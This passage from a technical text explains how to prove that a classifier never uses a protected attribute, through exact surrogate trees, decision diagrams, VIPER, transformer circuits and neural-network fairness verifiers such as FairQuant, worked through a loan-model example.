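In one experiment, Ma and Zhao used the same method to fit two surrogates that predict how well a classifier performs under different settings. One surrogate badly overrated 24.7 percent of randomly chosen settings, and the other 25.2 percent. When each picked the best of 1,000 settings, the first never chose a badly overrated one and the second always did. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend repeating the whole selection and checking only the settings it picks. About 300 such checks without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of selections fail. If each selection is made from 100 settings, an auditor who checked random settings instead would need about 30,000 checks without a failure to guarantee the same limit.

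These results concern searches for good designs, but the same lesson applies to classifiers like the loan model. A lender should run the audit on the applications it will receive, including those that brokers have adjusted to get approved, rather than on last year's records. Ma and Zhao also treat each audit result as valid for one fitted surrogate and one distribution of candidates, so the result no longer holds once someone retrains the surrogate or the distribution shifts.

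### Do impossible inputs matter?

One objection to testing unfamiliar inputs is that some of them describe people who can't exist, so a model that treats them unfairly harms nobody. For example, TREPAN could generate a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

The objection holds for claims about real decisions, provided something other than the dataset rules the input out. If the application software calculates age from a date of birth and rejects any tenure longer than the applicant's life, the analyst can exclude those combinations from D. Including them could also make a useful surrogate look bad. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a model is extrapolating when it makes predictions far from its training data, and that its poor performance there can distort tests of an explanation. Restricting the test to realistic inputs avoids this, but usually requires another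 model to generate them, and someone has to validate that model too.

However, an input that is missing from the data may still be possible, and a change such as the recession can make it common.

People can also create inputs that would never arise by accident. For example, someone can type "25.net" into a form that asks for an email address. If the network is supposed to keep invalid addresses out of a database, it has to reject such strings.

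A model whose rule uses group can still pass a test of attribute invariance if the test leaves out pairs that don't occur. A lender who only wants to limit current harm can leave these pairs out, but one who claims that the decision rule doesn't use group has to include them.

### Declaring a domain and refusing other inputs

An operator can block certain inputs instead of arguing that they won't occur. The operator declares a domain, checks every input against it and sends anything outside it to a person. The claim then covers only the inputs that the model will process.

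*Context-Adaptive Inference* takes a similar approach to surrogates, measuring faithfulness on a stated "use set" and flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. In the loan model, suppose the lender automates decisions only for applications with debt of 8 or less. The rule on income matches the model exactly on those 1,800 inputs, so group never affects an automatic decision. But someone has to review every application with debt 9, including many that the model would have handled correctly.

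The check has to be at least as reliable as the claim. One line of code is enough to check debt. A domain such as "ordinary customer questions" has no exact test, and a classifier for those questions will make mistakes, which would let the model process inputs that the claim doesn't cover.

Refusing unfamiliar inputs also wouldn't help in the recession, because every affected combination had already appeared in the data. To notice the change, the lender would have to monitor how often each combination occurs.

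The check can reintroduce dependence on group. Suppose it accepts only combinations found in past records, and all past applicants with income of at least 5, debt 9 and tenure 0 belonged to group A. A new applicant from group A with these values is approved automatically, while an otherwise identical applicant from group B must wait for a manual review. To prevent this, the domain must include both the group A and group B versions of an application, or neither.

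Declaring a domain doesn't prove the claim within it. An analyst who keeps excluding counterexamples will eventually have a domain with no known ones, but it may still contain some that nobody has found. The lender has only 1,800 inputs left, so it can check for these by running the model on all of them.

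## Surrogates that are exact or that replace the model

The rule on income was poor evidence about the loan model because the two disagreed on five inputs. To avoid this problem, an analyst can build an explanation that agrees with the model on every input, or the lender can retire the model and let the explanation make the decisions. Either way, a claim proved about the explanation also holds for whatever system decides real applications. But an exact explanation may be too large to compute or read, and a replacement may predict less accurately than the original model.

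### Born-again trees

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on each output. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, convert a forest into a single tree that gives the same output on every possible input. They took the name from the older sampling method mentioned earlier, which did not guarantee agreement. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. List every threshold that any tree in the forest uses, feature by feature. Together, these thresholds divide the input space into boxes called cells. All inputs in a cell get the same answer to every test in the forest, so they also get the same output.
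2. Treat any rectangular block of cells as a region. If every cell in a region has the same output, a single leaf is enough for it.
3. Otherwise, try every threshold that cuts the region in two, and keep the one that leads to the shallowest tree.
4. Store the result for each region, because the same region comes up many times.
5. Apply this to the region that covers the whole input space.

For a region R that is cut into a left part and a right part, the smallest possible depth is

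depth(R) = 0 if all cells in R have the same output, and otherwise the minimum over all cuts of 1 + max(depth(left), depth(right)).

Suppose the loan model is a forest whose trees use four tests: income of at least 5, debt of 9, tenure of 0, and group. These tests give 2⁴ = 16 cells and 3⁴ = 81 regions. The resulting tree needs all four tests and has at least five leaves, one of which refuses group B applicants with income of at least 5, debt of 9 and tenure of 0. This exception can't disappear, because leaving it out wouldn't improve any term in the formula.

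Even ten features with nine thresholds each give 10 billion cells and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ regions. Vidal and colleagues avoid evaluating most of these regions by using two facts: a region never needs a deeper tree than any region that contains it, and a binary search can find the best cut on each feature.

The experiments used forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep, with continuous features first sorted into ten bands. The table shows averages over ten forests per dataset. The last column is for a pruned version of the shallowest tree.

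| Dataset | Features | Leaves, shallowest exact tree | Seconds | Leaves, exact tree with fewest leaves | Seconds | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 2,279 | 39 | 890 | 1,381 | 36 |
| COMPAS | 12 | 120 | 0.01 | 37 | 0.10 | 31 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 17 | 71 | 0.05 | 39 | 0.23 | 16 |
| Pulsars | 8 | 20 | 0.01 | 12 | 0.01 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 460 | 0.91 | 170 | 18 | 79 |
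| Seeds | 7 | 451 | 0.37 | 215 | 6 | 22 |

In separate tests on subsets of the credit data, run time grew exponentially with the number of features. It fell as the number of records grew, because the trees in the forest then had more similar thresholds.

A person with some patience can read an exact tree with 37 leaves, but not one with 890. A computer can still use the larger tree to determine whether the forest has attribute invariance. It checks every pair of leaves with different outputs for values of the other features that satisfy the conditions of both leaves. If any pair has such values, they describe two applicants who differ only in group and get different decisions. If no pair does, the forest has attribute invariance. For a tree with 2,279 leaves, this takes at most about 2.6 million comparisons.

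Vidal and colleagues also describe a faster version for larger forests. In each region, it samples 1,000 cells and chooses a cut based on their outputs. If all 1,000 have the same output, it runs a solver, a program that either finds an exception elsewhere in the region or proves that none exists. It creates a leaf only after such a proof. TREPAN, by contrast, closes a branch once it is likely enough that 95 percent of the inputs agree. The faster version took 0.28 seconds on average, and its trees were still exact, though about 20 percent larger. It also ran in under a minute on a dataset with 50 features and over 130,000 records.

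The pruned trees in the last column are not exact. Many leaves of an exact tree cover combinations that never occur in the training data, such as a pregnant man, so Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training records on one side. Accuracy fell from 95.3 to 94.6 percent for breast cancer, rose from 74.6 to 75.0 percent for diabetes, and stayed the same for the other datasets. However, pruning can also remove a leaf that disproves a claim of "never". If the loan model's training data had no group B applicants with income of at least 5, debt 9 and tenure 0, pruning would remove the one leaf that refuses them, and the tree would approve everyone with income of at least 5.

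### What it costs to check equivalence

Checking whether two decision trees are equivalent is easy. The analyst compares each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other, and any overlap between leaves with different outputs contains a counterexample. For two trees with 1,000 leaves each, this takes a million comparisons.

Checking whether a tree is equivalent to a forest is much harder. Vidal and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large forest. For example, a tree with a single leaf, "refuse", is equivalent to a forest exactly when the forest never approves anyone. Checking this surrogate is therefore the same task as checking the universal claim directly.

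An exact surrogate is useful mainly when people have many questions about the same model. Building it can take a lot of computation, but people can then answer each question using only the tree.

Another option is to shrink the forest without changing its outputs. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Emine and colleagues that reweights the trees, setting many weights to zero, and then searches for an input on which the smaller forest disagrees with the original. Each such input becomes a constraint on the weights, and the process repeats until no such input remains. L\* uses the same loop for automata, but here a solver can answer the equivalence query exactly.

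Some newer versions require the smaller forest to agree with the original only in a region that contains a chosen share of the data. They can remove more trees, but a claim about the smaller forest carries over to the original only inside that region.

### Decision diagrams and the test for biased decisions

A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that branches can rejoin, so it doesn't have to repeat identical subtrees. Researchers can compile some classifiers into decision diagrams that make the same decision as the original classifier on every input. These classifiers include Bayesian networks with discrete features and certain neural networks.

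Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use such diagrams to test for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features would change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. A classifier that is unbiased in this sense has attribute invariance.

Their test relies on sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Darwiche and Hirth prove two results:

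- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons includes a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when at least one sufficient reason for at least one of its decisions includes a protected feature.

An unbiased decision can therefore reveal that a classifier is biased. In one example, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed an entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result are enough. But her grades and hometown are also a sufficient reason, so the classifier must treat some other pair of applicants differently because of their hometowns.

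The same reasoning works on the loan model. The model approves an applicant from group A with income 7, debt 3 and tenure 4. This approval has three sufficient reasons, each combining income of at least 5 with one other condition: debt below 9, tenure above 0, or membership in group A. The third reason includes group, so the classifier is biased. All 500 approvals in group A have a sufficient reason that includes group, although only 10 of the 2,000 possible decisions are biased. An analyst with an exact diagram can therefore use a single ordinary approval in group A to expose an exception that a large random sample could miss.

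An approval in group B with the same income, debt and tenure would reveal no bias, because neither of its sufficient reasons includes group. Finding no protected feature in the reasons for one decision doesn't show that the classifier is unbiased.

Listing every reason is often impractical, since a decision can have exponentially many, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out. Darwiche and Hirth avoid this by rewriting the diagram as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that outputs true when the classifier makes the decision in question. To test one applicant's decision, they:

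1. Add a route through each test that is open when both of its branches lead to the decision, since the test's answer then doesn't matter.
2. Set every fact that isn't true of the applicant to false.
3. Set the remaining facts about unprotected features to true.
4. Check whether the circuit still outputs true when all facts about protected features are false. If it does, the decision is unbiased.

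This takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. But the circuit can be exponentially large in the number of features, so compiling the classifier may be the hard part.

A lender who wants to show that no decision is biased needs to do more than test single applicants. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) extends the method to describe all of a classifier's biased decisions at once. If no input fits the description, the classifier has attribute invariance over every possible combination of features. A simpler check works for a single protected feature. In a decision diagram that tests features in a fixed order and has no redundant parts, a feature appears only if it changes some decision. The absence of group from such a diagram therefore proves that group never changes a decision, which its absence from an ordinary surrogate does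 not prove.

### Why exact trees for neural networks grow so large

Many neural networks use ReLU neurons, which calculate a weighted sum and output it if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network also has an exact tree form. Suppose that a small network has two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, income − debt) and h₂ = max(0, tenure − 2),

and approves an applicant when h₁ + h₂ > 4. The tree first tests whether income exceeds debt, then whether tenure exceeds 2. Each of its four leaves holds a simple rule:

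- If both are true, approve when income − debt + tenure > 6.
- If only income exceeds debt, approve when income − debt > 4.
- If only tenure exceeds 2, approve when tenure > 6.
- If neither is true, refuse.

The same construction works for deeper networks. Once the tree has fixed which neurons in the earlier layers are active, each neuron in the next layer is a weighted sum of the original inputs, so the tree can test its sign too. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, each with its own leaf. In *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) tried to verify ReLU networks with as few as 16 such neurons, which have up to 65,536 patterns. A network with 100 neurons has up to about 10³⁰ patterns.

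Not every pattern can occur. With two inputs, a single layer of 16 neurons divides the plane into at most 137 regions. But more patterns become possible as the number of inputs grows, and many networks have thousands of inputs.

Even a small exact tree of this kind may be hard to interpret, because its tests compare weighted sums of many features rather than single features. If group has a nonzero weight in the first layer, it can appear in tests throughout the tree, even if its effects cancel out in every decision. Vidal and colleagues consider exact surrogates usually impossible to achieve for neural networks.

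### VIPER: verify the tree and deploy it

If the tree will replace the network, it doesn't have to match the network exactly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, follow this approach for policies, which are models that choose an action at each step of a task. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses a trained network as a teacher:

1. Let the network perform the task, and record the states it encounters and the actions it chooses.
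2. Resample these records, giving more weight to states where a bad action would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to them.
4. Let the tree perform the task, record which action the network would have chosen in each state, and add these records to the others.
5. Repeat from step 2, and return the tree that does best in validation.

Step 4 deals with a problem from the previous section. A tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, so it reaches situations that are missing from the network's own records. VIPER records what the network would do in those situations.

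The weight in step 2 is the network's expected reward if it acts as usual minus its expected reward after the worst possible action. Fidelity, by contrast, counts all disagreements equally. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a tree that rarely disagrees with the network earns no reward, while another that disagrees much more often earns nearly as much as the network.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and achieved perfect scores on the video game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a cart. For Pong, the tree received positions and speeds instead of an image.

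In the simplified game, a ball bounces around a frictionless box, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom without hitting the paddle. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses a game in which the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed of at least 1. They only had to show that the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, because the argument then applies again from there. The tree applies a fixed rule in each part of the state space, and the ball and paddle move in straight lines between bounces, so the whole problem consists of linear inequalities that a solver can check.

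The solver found a counterexample, a starting position from which the tree loses. With a slightly longer paddle, the tree provably never loses. This fix changed the game and not the tree, so the claim holds only with the longer paddle.

The proof for the pole is narrower because it covers the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics, which is accurate only while the pole stays nearly upright.

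None of these proofs covers the networks used to train the trees. The network might lose the simplified game from a position where the tree wins, but that doesn't matter as long as the tree is the one playing.

### The case for replacement

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should, whenever possible, use a model they can understand in the first place. According to Vidal and Ferry, she warned that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and potential error to the model it is meant to explain.

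This argument is strong for claims of absence. If the lender adopts the rule "approve when income is at least 5", anyone can see that the rule does not use group. The lender no longer needs to measure fidelity, and the only drawback is that five of the 2,000 possible inputs get a different decision than before. If there was no good reason for the original model to refuse those applicants, the change is an improvement.

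The main objection is that complex models often predict better. Vidal and Ferry agree that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks, where forests and similar ensembles still do best on tabular data. A bank that switched to a simple tree might make more bad loans and refuse more people who would have repaid.

Rudin replies that many prediction problems have a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy. If so, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple, and the task is to find it. Poor search may explain part of the apparent gap. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which trees built by a global search were a few percentage points more accurate than trees built greedily.

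Pruned born-again trees offer some further support. Vidal and colleagues chose datasets on which a forest clearly outperformed a single greedy tree. Yet a pruned tree with an average of 16 leaves matched the forest's accuracy on credit risk, and one with 31 leaves matched it on COMPAS. After pruning, the trees could no longer prove claims about the forest, but a lender could deploy one and make claims about the tree itself. However, the forests were small, and the result doesn't extend to images or text, where no short tree comes close to a neural network's accuracy.

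A compromise is to replace the model only for some inputs. In the hybrid models that Vidal and Ferry describe, a short list of rules decides the cases it covers, and a complex model decides the rest. The share of cases decided by the rules is a measure of the system's transparency. A claim that the system never uses group would be easy to check for those cases. The other cases would still need evidence about the complex model, and the criteria for choosing between the rules and the model must not use group either.

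An interpretable model can also be unfair. As the first section explained, a readable rule that uses postcode has attribute invariance but may disadvantage one group. Replacing a model with an interpretable one makes such a rule easier to notice, but somebody still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Rebuilding part of a transformer

No short tree can replace a whole language model, but it may be possible to replace one small part. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to explain how a transformer the size of GPT-2 performs two narrow tasks. One is choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and the other is choosing a square or curly closing bracket. Both tasks measure only which of the two symbols the model prefers.

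Somani first looked for circuits. Here a circuit keeps a subset of the connections between the model's components and sets the contribution of every other connection to zero. After choosing each circuit on one set of prompts, Somani tested it once on fresh ones, then added those to the prompts for the next attempt:

| Prompts used to choose the circuits | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
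|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The first bracket circuit made no mistakes on the prompts used to choose it, but it failed on nine of the next 256. The quote circuit passed two tests, then failed on one prompt in the third. The final bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it had 340 connections and kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model.

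In a separate experiment, Somani tested short programs as explanations of circuits from other researchers' transformers. The method fits a small neural network to the circuit's behavior, then uses a solver to search for an input on which the program and the small network disagree. One program for closing quotations matched every example used to fit it, but the solver refuted it with a three-symbol input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The program chose a double quotation mark, while the circuit and the small network both chose a single quotation mark. The program's answer looks more sensible, but an explanation has to reproduce the circuit's mistakes too. A program for the bracket task passed the same check on every input in its limited domain.

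Since the search for small exact circuits in the GPT-2-sized model had failed, Somani changed the model instead:

1. Declare a domain of 1,280 prompts, half for each type of quotation mark.
2. Replace the attention calculation in two heads with short programs that select positions in the text by simple rules.
3. Freeze all other parameters, and adjust only those that carry information through the two heads.
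4. Extract a circuit again. The result has three connections and needs only one of the two programs.
5. Check the circuit on all 1,280 prompts in exact arithmetic.

The circuit chose the correct quotation mark on every prompt, and irrelevant changes to the text did not affect its choice. Each connection was necessary for 640 of the prompts. Somani also proved that the choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal state changes by up to 0.01. The whole check took 67 seconds.

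As Somani acknowledges, running the circuit on each prompt would have been enough to show that its 1,280 choices are correct. The proof adds the result about small internal changes, which cover infinitely many cases. Strictly, the proof applies to a version of the circuit that uses exact fractions, whose outputs differed from the running program's by at most about one part in 100 million.

Somani does not claim that the unmodified model works this way or that the new circuit is correct on other prompts. The circuit fails on an input that the solver found outside the declared domain. Building the circuit used all 1,280 prompts, so none were left for a held-out test.

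When both selected heads were removed from the model without the programs, it still chose the correct quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way to do the task. In earlier attempts, Somani had retrained the whole model after installing the programs. The retrained model gave the right answers, but removing both programs did not change its decisions. A proof that a circuit never shows a behavior would therefore not rule out the behavior in the full model, which may reach its answers without using that circuit.

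### Proofs about surrogates that do not transfer

As with the extracted automata, an analyst can check a counterexample found in an inexact surrogate by running the original model on it, but has no such way to confirm that a proof about the surrogate also holds for the original.

Baheri and Laguna Peralta, for example, studied neural networks that imitate simulations of a substance that spreads, drifts and decays. A correct simulation never produces a negative concentration, and the total amount of the substance never grows. The researchers tried to verify that the networks had both properties for all smooth starting conditions within set limits.

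They first translated ten tiny networks, with 85 to 117 parameters each, into an exact form that a solver can handle. The solver proved that two networks never produce negative concentrations and found counterexamples for five. It ran out of time on the other three, all of which contain ReLU neurons. It also showed that all ten networks can increase the total amount by more than the tolerance of 0.05.

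To verify larger networks, Baheri and Laguna Peralta simplified them. They took the part of each layer that combines information from the whole grid of points, calculated its output for one reference input, and used that output for every input. The solver could then prove within about two seconds that none of the eight simplified networks produces a negative concentration. But these proofs don't apply to the original networks. Those also produced no negative concentrations on the test data, which is encouraging but is only test evidence.

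For the total amount, the solver found counterexamples in four of the simplified networks and ran out of time on the other four. Three of the four were also counterexamples in the original networks, where the total grew by 0.25 to 0.63. In the fourth, the total grew by only 0.02, which is within the tolerance.

A proof about an approximate surrogate can transfer to the original model if the approximation error also has a proven limit. Suppose the surrogate's output is always at least 0.3 and never differs from the original's by more than 0.2. The original's output is then always at least 0.1. But the limit of 0.2 has to hold for every input in the domain, so it is itself a universal claim about the original, and an average error measured on test data is not enough to establish it.

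In Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, the surrogate replaces the camera and not the model that makes the decisions. The task is to prove that an automatic braking system always stops a car before it hits an obstacle. The system sees camera images, and no formula describes every image a camera could take. The researchers therefore use a neural network that generates an image from the car's distance and speed, plus a few numbers for variation such as lighting. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and looked for a crash or a proof of safety, cell by cell. With the color generator, they have yet to analyze 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells:

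| Image generator | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, from earlier work | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Color, new | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The grayscale result is complete, since every cell has an answer. But on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the generator's images scored only 0.449 against frames not used to train it. The new color generator scored 0.823 on color frames, but its verification run used a different image-reading network from the published benchmark's, because the original takes much more computation to verify.

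Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system when it runs on generated images, and that no formal guarantee links the generator to the camera. Even the comparison frames came from a driving simulator. If a real camera produced an image outside the generator's range, perhaps because of glare on a wet road, the braking system could misjudge the distance and crash after starting in a cell that the researchers had proved safe.

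## Formal verification of the model itself

In formal verification, a program called a verifier takes the model itself, including its weights or trees, and tries to prove that a precise property holds on every input in the domain D. The proof doesn't have to be transferred from a surrogate to the model.

### Two copies of the model

A verifier searches for a counterexample and reports a proof once it has ruled out every possible one. A counterexample to attribute invariance is a pair of inputs, so the analyst gives the verifier two identical copies of the model and has it look for values that meet four conditions:

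1. The first copy receives (x, a) and the second receives (x′, a′), both from D.
2. x = x′, so the two applicants match on everything except the protected attribute.
3. a ≠ a′.
4. The two copies give different outputs.

Any solution is a counterexample to invariance, which an analyst can confirm by running the model twice. If there is no solution, the model has attribute invariance over D. For the loan model, one solution is income 7, debt 9 and tenure 0, with group A in one copy and group B in the other. If D includes only debts of 8 or less, there is no solution.

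Researchers developed most neural network verifiers to check robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input leave its label unchanged. This check needs only one copy of the network, because the analyst knows in advance which label the network should return. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) point out in *FairQuant* that extending the check to the whole domain would require the network to make the same decision about everyone. They therefore merged two copies of a network into one and ran α,β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, on the result. It found counterexamples to invariance within seconds.

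### A hiring network worked by hand

Kim and colleagues illustrate their own method with a network that makes hiring decisions. Its inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and gender g, which is 0 for women and 1 for men. It has two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2s + 0.5g + 1.2e)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e)

The network hires the applicant if 0.2h₁ − h₂ is above 0.

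The invariance check uses two copies of the network. One receives a woman's data and the other a man's, with the same score and experience. The copies have four neurons in total, and each is either on, when the sum inside it is positive, or off, when it outputs 0. In each of the 16 possible combinations, the outputs are linear formulas. Checking the combinations separately is called case splitting.

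Bound propagation reduces the number of cases. It starts from the ranges of the inputs and calculates the range of each neuron in turn. The sum inside h₁ lies between 2 and 16 for the woman and between 2.5 and 16.5 for the man, so h₁ is always on. The sum inside h₂ lies between −1 and 1.8 for the woman and between −0.3 and 2.5 for the man, so h₂ can be on or off in either copy. But the man's sum is always 0.7 higher than the woman's, so h₂ can't be on for her and off for him. Three cases remain:

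| h₂ | Woman's output | Man's output |
|---|---|---|
| Off for both | 0.4s + 0.24e | 0.4s + 0.24e + 0.1 |
| On for the man only | 0.4s + 0.24e | 0.6s − 0.16e − 0.6 |
| On for both | 0.6s − 0.16e | 0.6s − 0.16e − 0.6 |

When h₂ is off for both applicants, both outputs are positive and the decision is to hire both. When h₂ is on for both, the decisions differ whenever 0.6s − 0.16e is above 0 but no higher than 0.6. With a score of 1 and three years of experience, the woman's output is 0.12 and the man's is −0.48, so she is hired and he is rejected, which refutes invariance. Among the 30 possible pairs with whole-number scores and years, the decisions differ in 6, always in the woman's favor.

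If D covers only scores of 3 or more, the man's output is at least 0.6 × 3 − 0.16 × 5 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the woman's is at least 1. The network hires both applicants in every case, which proves invariance over this smaller domain. The proof also covers fractional scores and years, so it applies to infinitely many pairs.

Bound propagation alone would not have proved this. If a woman's score is at least 3, then 0.2h₁ is at least 1.2 and h₂ is at most 1.4, so the bounds show only that her output is at least −0.2. The calculation combines the lowest h₁, which requires no experience, with the highest h₂, which requires five years. To avoid such impossible combinations, many verifiers store each bound as a formula in the inputs. They can also split the range of an input rather than split on a neuron. Kim and colleagues' method does both. It proves invariance first for scores of 4 and 5, then for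 a score of 3.

A verifier is sound if every proof it reports is correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Bound propagation alone is sound but not complete. Adding case splitting makes it complete for ReLU networks, but each additional neuron can double the number of cases.

### How hard it is to prove that a feature is unused

Bassan and colleagues, whose global sufficient reasons the first section described, also define what it means for a model not to use a feature. A feature is globally redundant if removing it from any sufficient reason for any decision leaves a sufficient reason. They prove that every feature is either globally redundant or necessary for at least one decision, meaning that changing it alone would change that decision. A protected attribute with two values is therefore globally redundant exactly when the model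 has attribute invariance over all possible inputs.

Their main results concern how the time to check redundancy grows with the size of the model, for features with two values:

| Model | Redundant for every decision | Redundant for one given decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Single-layer network | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer network | coNP-complete | Harder still |

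An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm settles every large case in a reasonable time.

Even a single-layer network is hard to check, although it only adds up weights. Suppose that one approves an applicant when

3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ + 14x₄ + group ≥ T,

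where every feature is 0 or 1. Group can change the decision only if some of the other weights add up to exactly T − 1. With T = 13 it can, because 3 + 9 = 12. With T = 12 it can't, because no selection of these weights adds up to 11. Group is then redundant even though its weight isn't zero. Finding weights that add up to a given target is the subset-sum problem, which Bassan and colleagues use in their hardness proofs for linear models. Four weights have only 16 possible selections, but 100 weights have about 10³⁰. There are shortcuts when the weights are small whole numbers, but none that always works.

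The table also shows that for trees and multilayer networks, redundancy is easier to check for all decisions at once than for a single decision. One decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. For a neural network, a verifier can find this set of features with about one query per feature.

These results support basing a claim of "never" on a tree, as long as the claim is about the tree itself. If no test in the tree uses group, the tree has attribute invariance. If some test does, the tree may still have it, for example because the branches for groups A and B are identical. Comparing pairs of leaves quickly determines whether it does.

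These complexity results also limit what extracting a tree from a network can achieve. If an algorithm could always turn a neural network into an equivalent tree in polynomial time, analysts could use the tree to check redundancy for the network in polynomial time. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. An easily readable tree extracted from a large network therefore usually either lacks a proof of equivalence or took a great deal of computation to produce.

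### Fairness verifiers for neural networks

In *Fairify*, Biswas (2022) describes a verifier for attribute invariance and tests it on 25 neural networks. The verifier divides the input domain into a fixed number of parts, simplifies the network for each part, and passes the result to an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution.

FairQuant, the verifier that Kim and colleagues built, divides the domain only where necessary. For each part, it calculates one range of outputs for each group, and there are three possible results:

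- If both ranges are positive or both are negative, everyone in that part gets the same decision, so the part is certified as fair.
- If one range is positive and the other negative, every pair in that part violates invariance.
- Otherwise the part is undecided, and FairQuant splits it along the input that seems to affect the output most.

It stops after 20 splits, or from 15 splits onward if random sampling finds a counterexample in the part.

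Kim and colleagues ran both programs on the 25 networks and seven new ones, with a limit of 30 minutes per network. The percentages are shares of the whole input domain, with every combination of features counting equally:

| Dataset and attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0.4–71 seconds |
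| German credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 seconds |
| Adult income, gender | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 0.9 seconds–8 minutes |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 0.01–101 seconds |

FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, so none of them has attribute invariance. Fairify found counterexamples in 20. For one of the German credit networks, Fairify found none in 30 minutes, while FairQuant found nine in about a second and certified 99.8 percent of the domain. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, mention an earlier study that used an SMT solver and could verify only 2 of 40 models as fair. In tests like these, a model that receives the protected attribute usually uses it for some inputs. An analyst who concluded from a surrogate without that attribute that the model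 never uses it would have been wrong about all 32 networks.

A certified share is a limit on frequency, like the limits based on fidelity, but it has no sampling error. It does depend on how the possible inputs are counted. The German credit domain contains over 435 trillion possible people, while the dataset has 1,000. Kim and colleagues note that their method can also weight parts of the domain by how common they are.

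An undecided part is not evidence of unfairness. FairQuant can't certify a part that contains both approvals and refusals, so even a network whose decisions didn't depend on the attribute could have undecided parts along the boundary between the two. The two-copy search avoids this problem because it compares the copies on the same applicant.

*Correct-By-Construction* starts training from networks that Fairify has already verified as fair over the entire input space, instead of verifying a network after training. These starting networks are less accurate, but the argument that the trained networks are fair builds on that initial proof.

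### Readable conditions for tree ensembles

When a model violates invariance, the lender still needs to know for which applicants it is safe to use. Calzavara and colleagues wrote a program that finds this out for tree ensembles such as random forests. It outputs short conditions, each with a proof that changing the protected attribute never changes the decision for anyone who meets the condition.

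First, it analyzes the structure of the trees and returns a set of boxes, or ranges of feature values, that together contain every input for which changing the attribute could change the output. The boxes may also contain inputs for which the change makes no difference, but the analysis is still sound because every input outside them is certainly fair.

The second stage describes the region outside the boxes. For the loan model, one box is enough: income of at least 5, debt of 9 and tenure of 0. An input is outside this box if it meets any of these conditions:

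- Income is below 5.
- Debt is below 9.
- Tenure is above 0.

Together, they cover every input except the ten for which group changes the decision.

With more than one box, a condition may avoid one but overlap another. In an example by Calzavara and colleagues, the first box is 1 < x₁ ≤ 5 and 3 < x₂ ≤ 8, and the second is 4 < x₁ ≤ 7 and 2 < x₂ ≤ 6. The condition x₁ > 5 avoids only the first box and x₂ > 6 avoids only the second, but an input that meets both conditions is outside both boxes. The program starts with single conditions, keeps those that avoid every box, and combines the rest into longer ones. An analyst can stop it at any time, and the conditions found so far will still be valid. If it runs to the end, the conditions cover everything outside the boxes.

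Calzavara and colleagues tested this on small random forests, with sex as the protected attribute, and stopped after six rounds. For the largest forests, which had 13 trees with a depth of up to six, the table shows how many inputs met none of the conditions:

| Dataset | Test records not covered | Random inputs not covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.6% | 23.5% | About 30 minutes |
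| German credit | 41.5% | 57.1% | 5 minutes |
| Health | 2.0% | 25.9% | 13 seconds |

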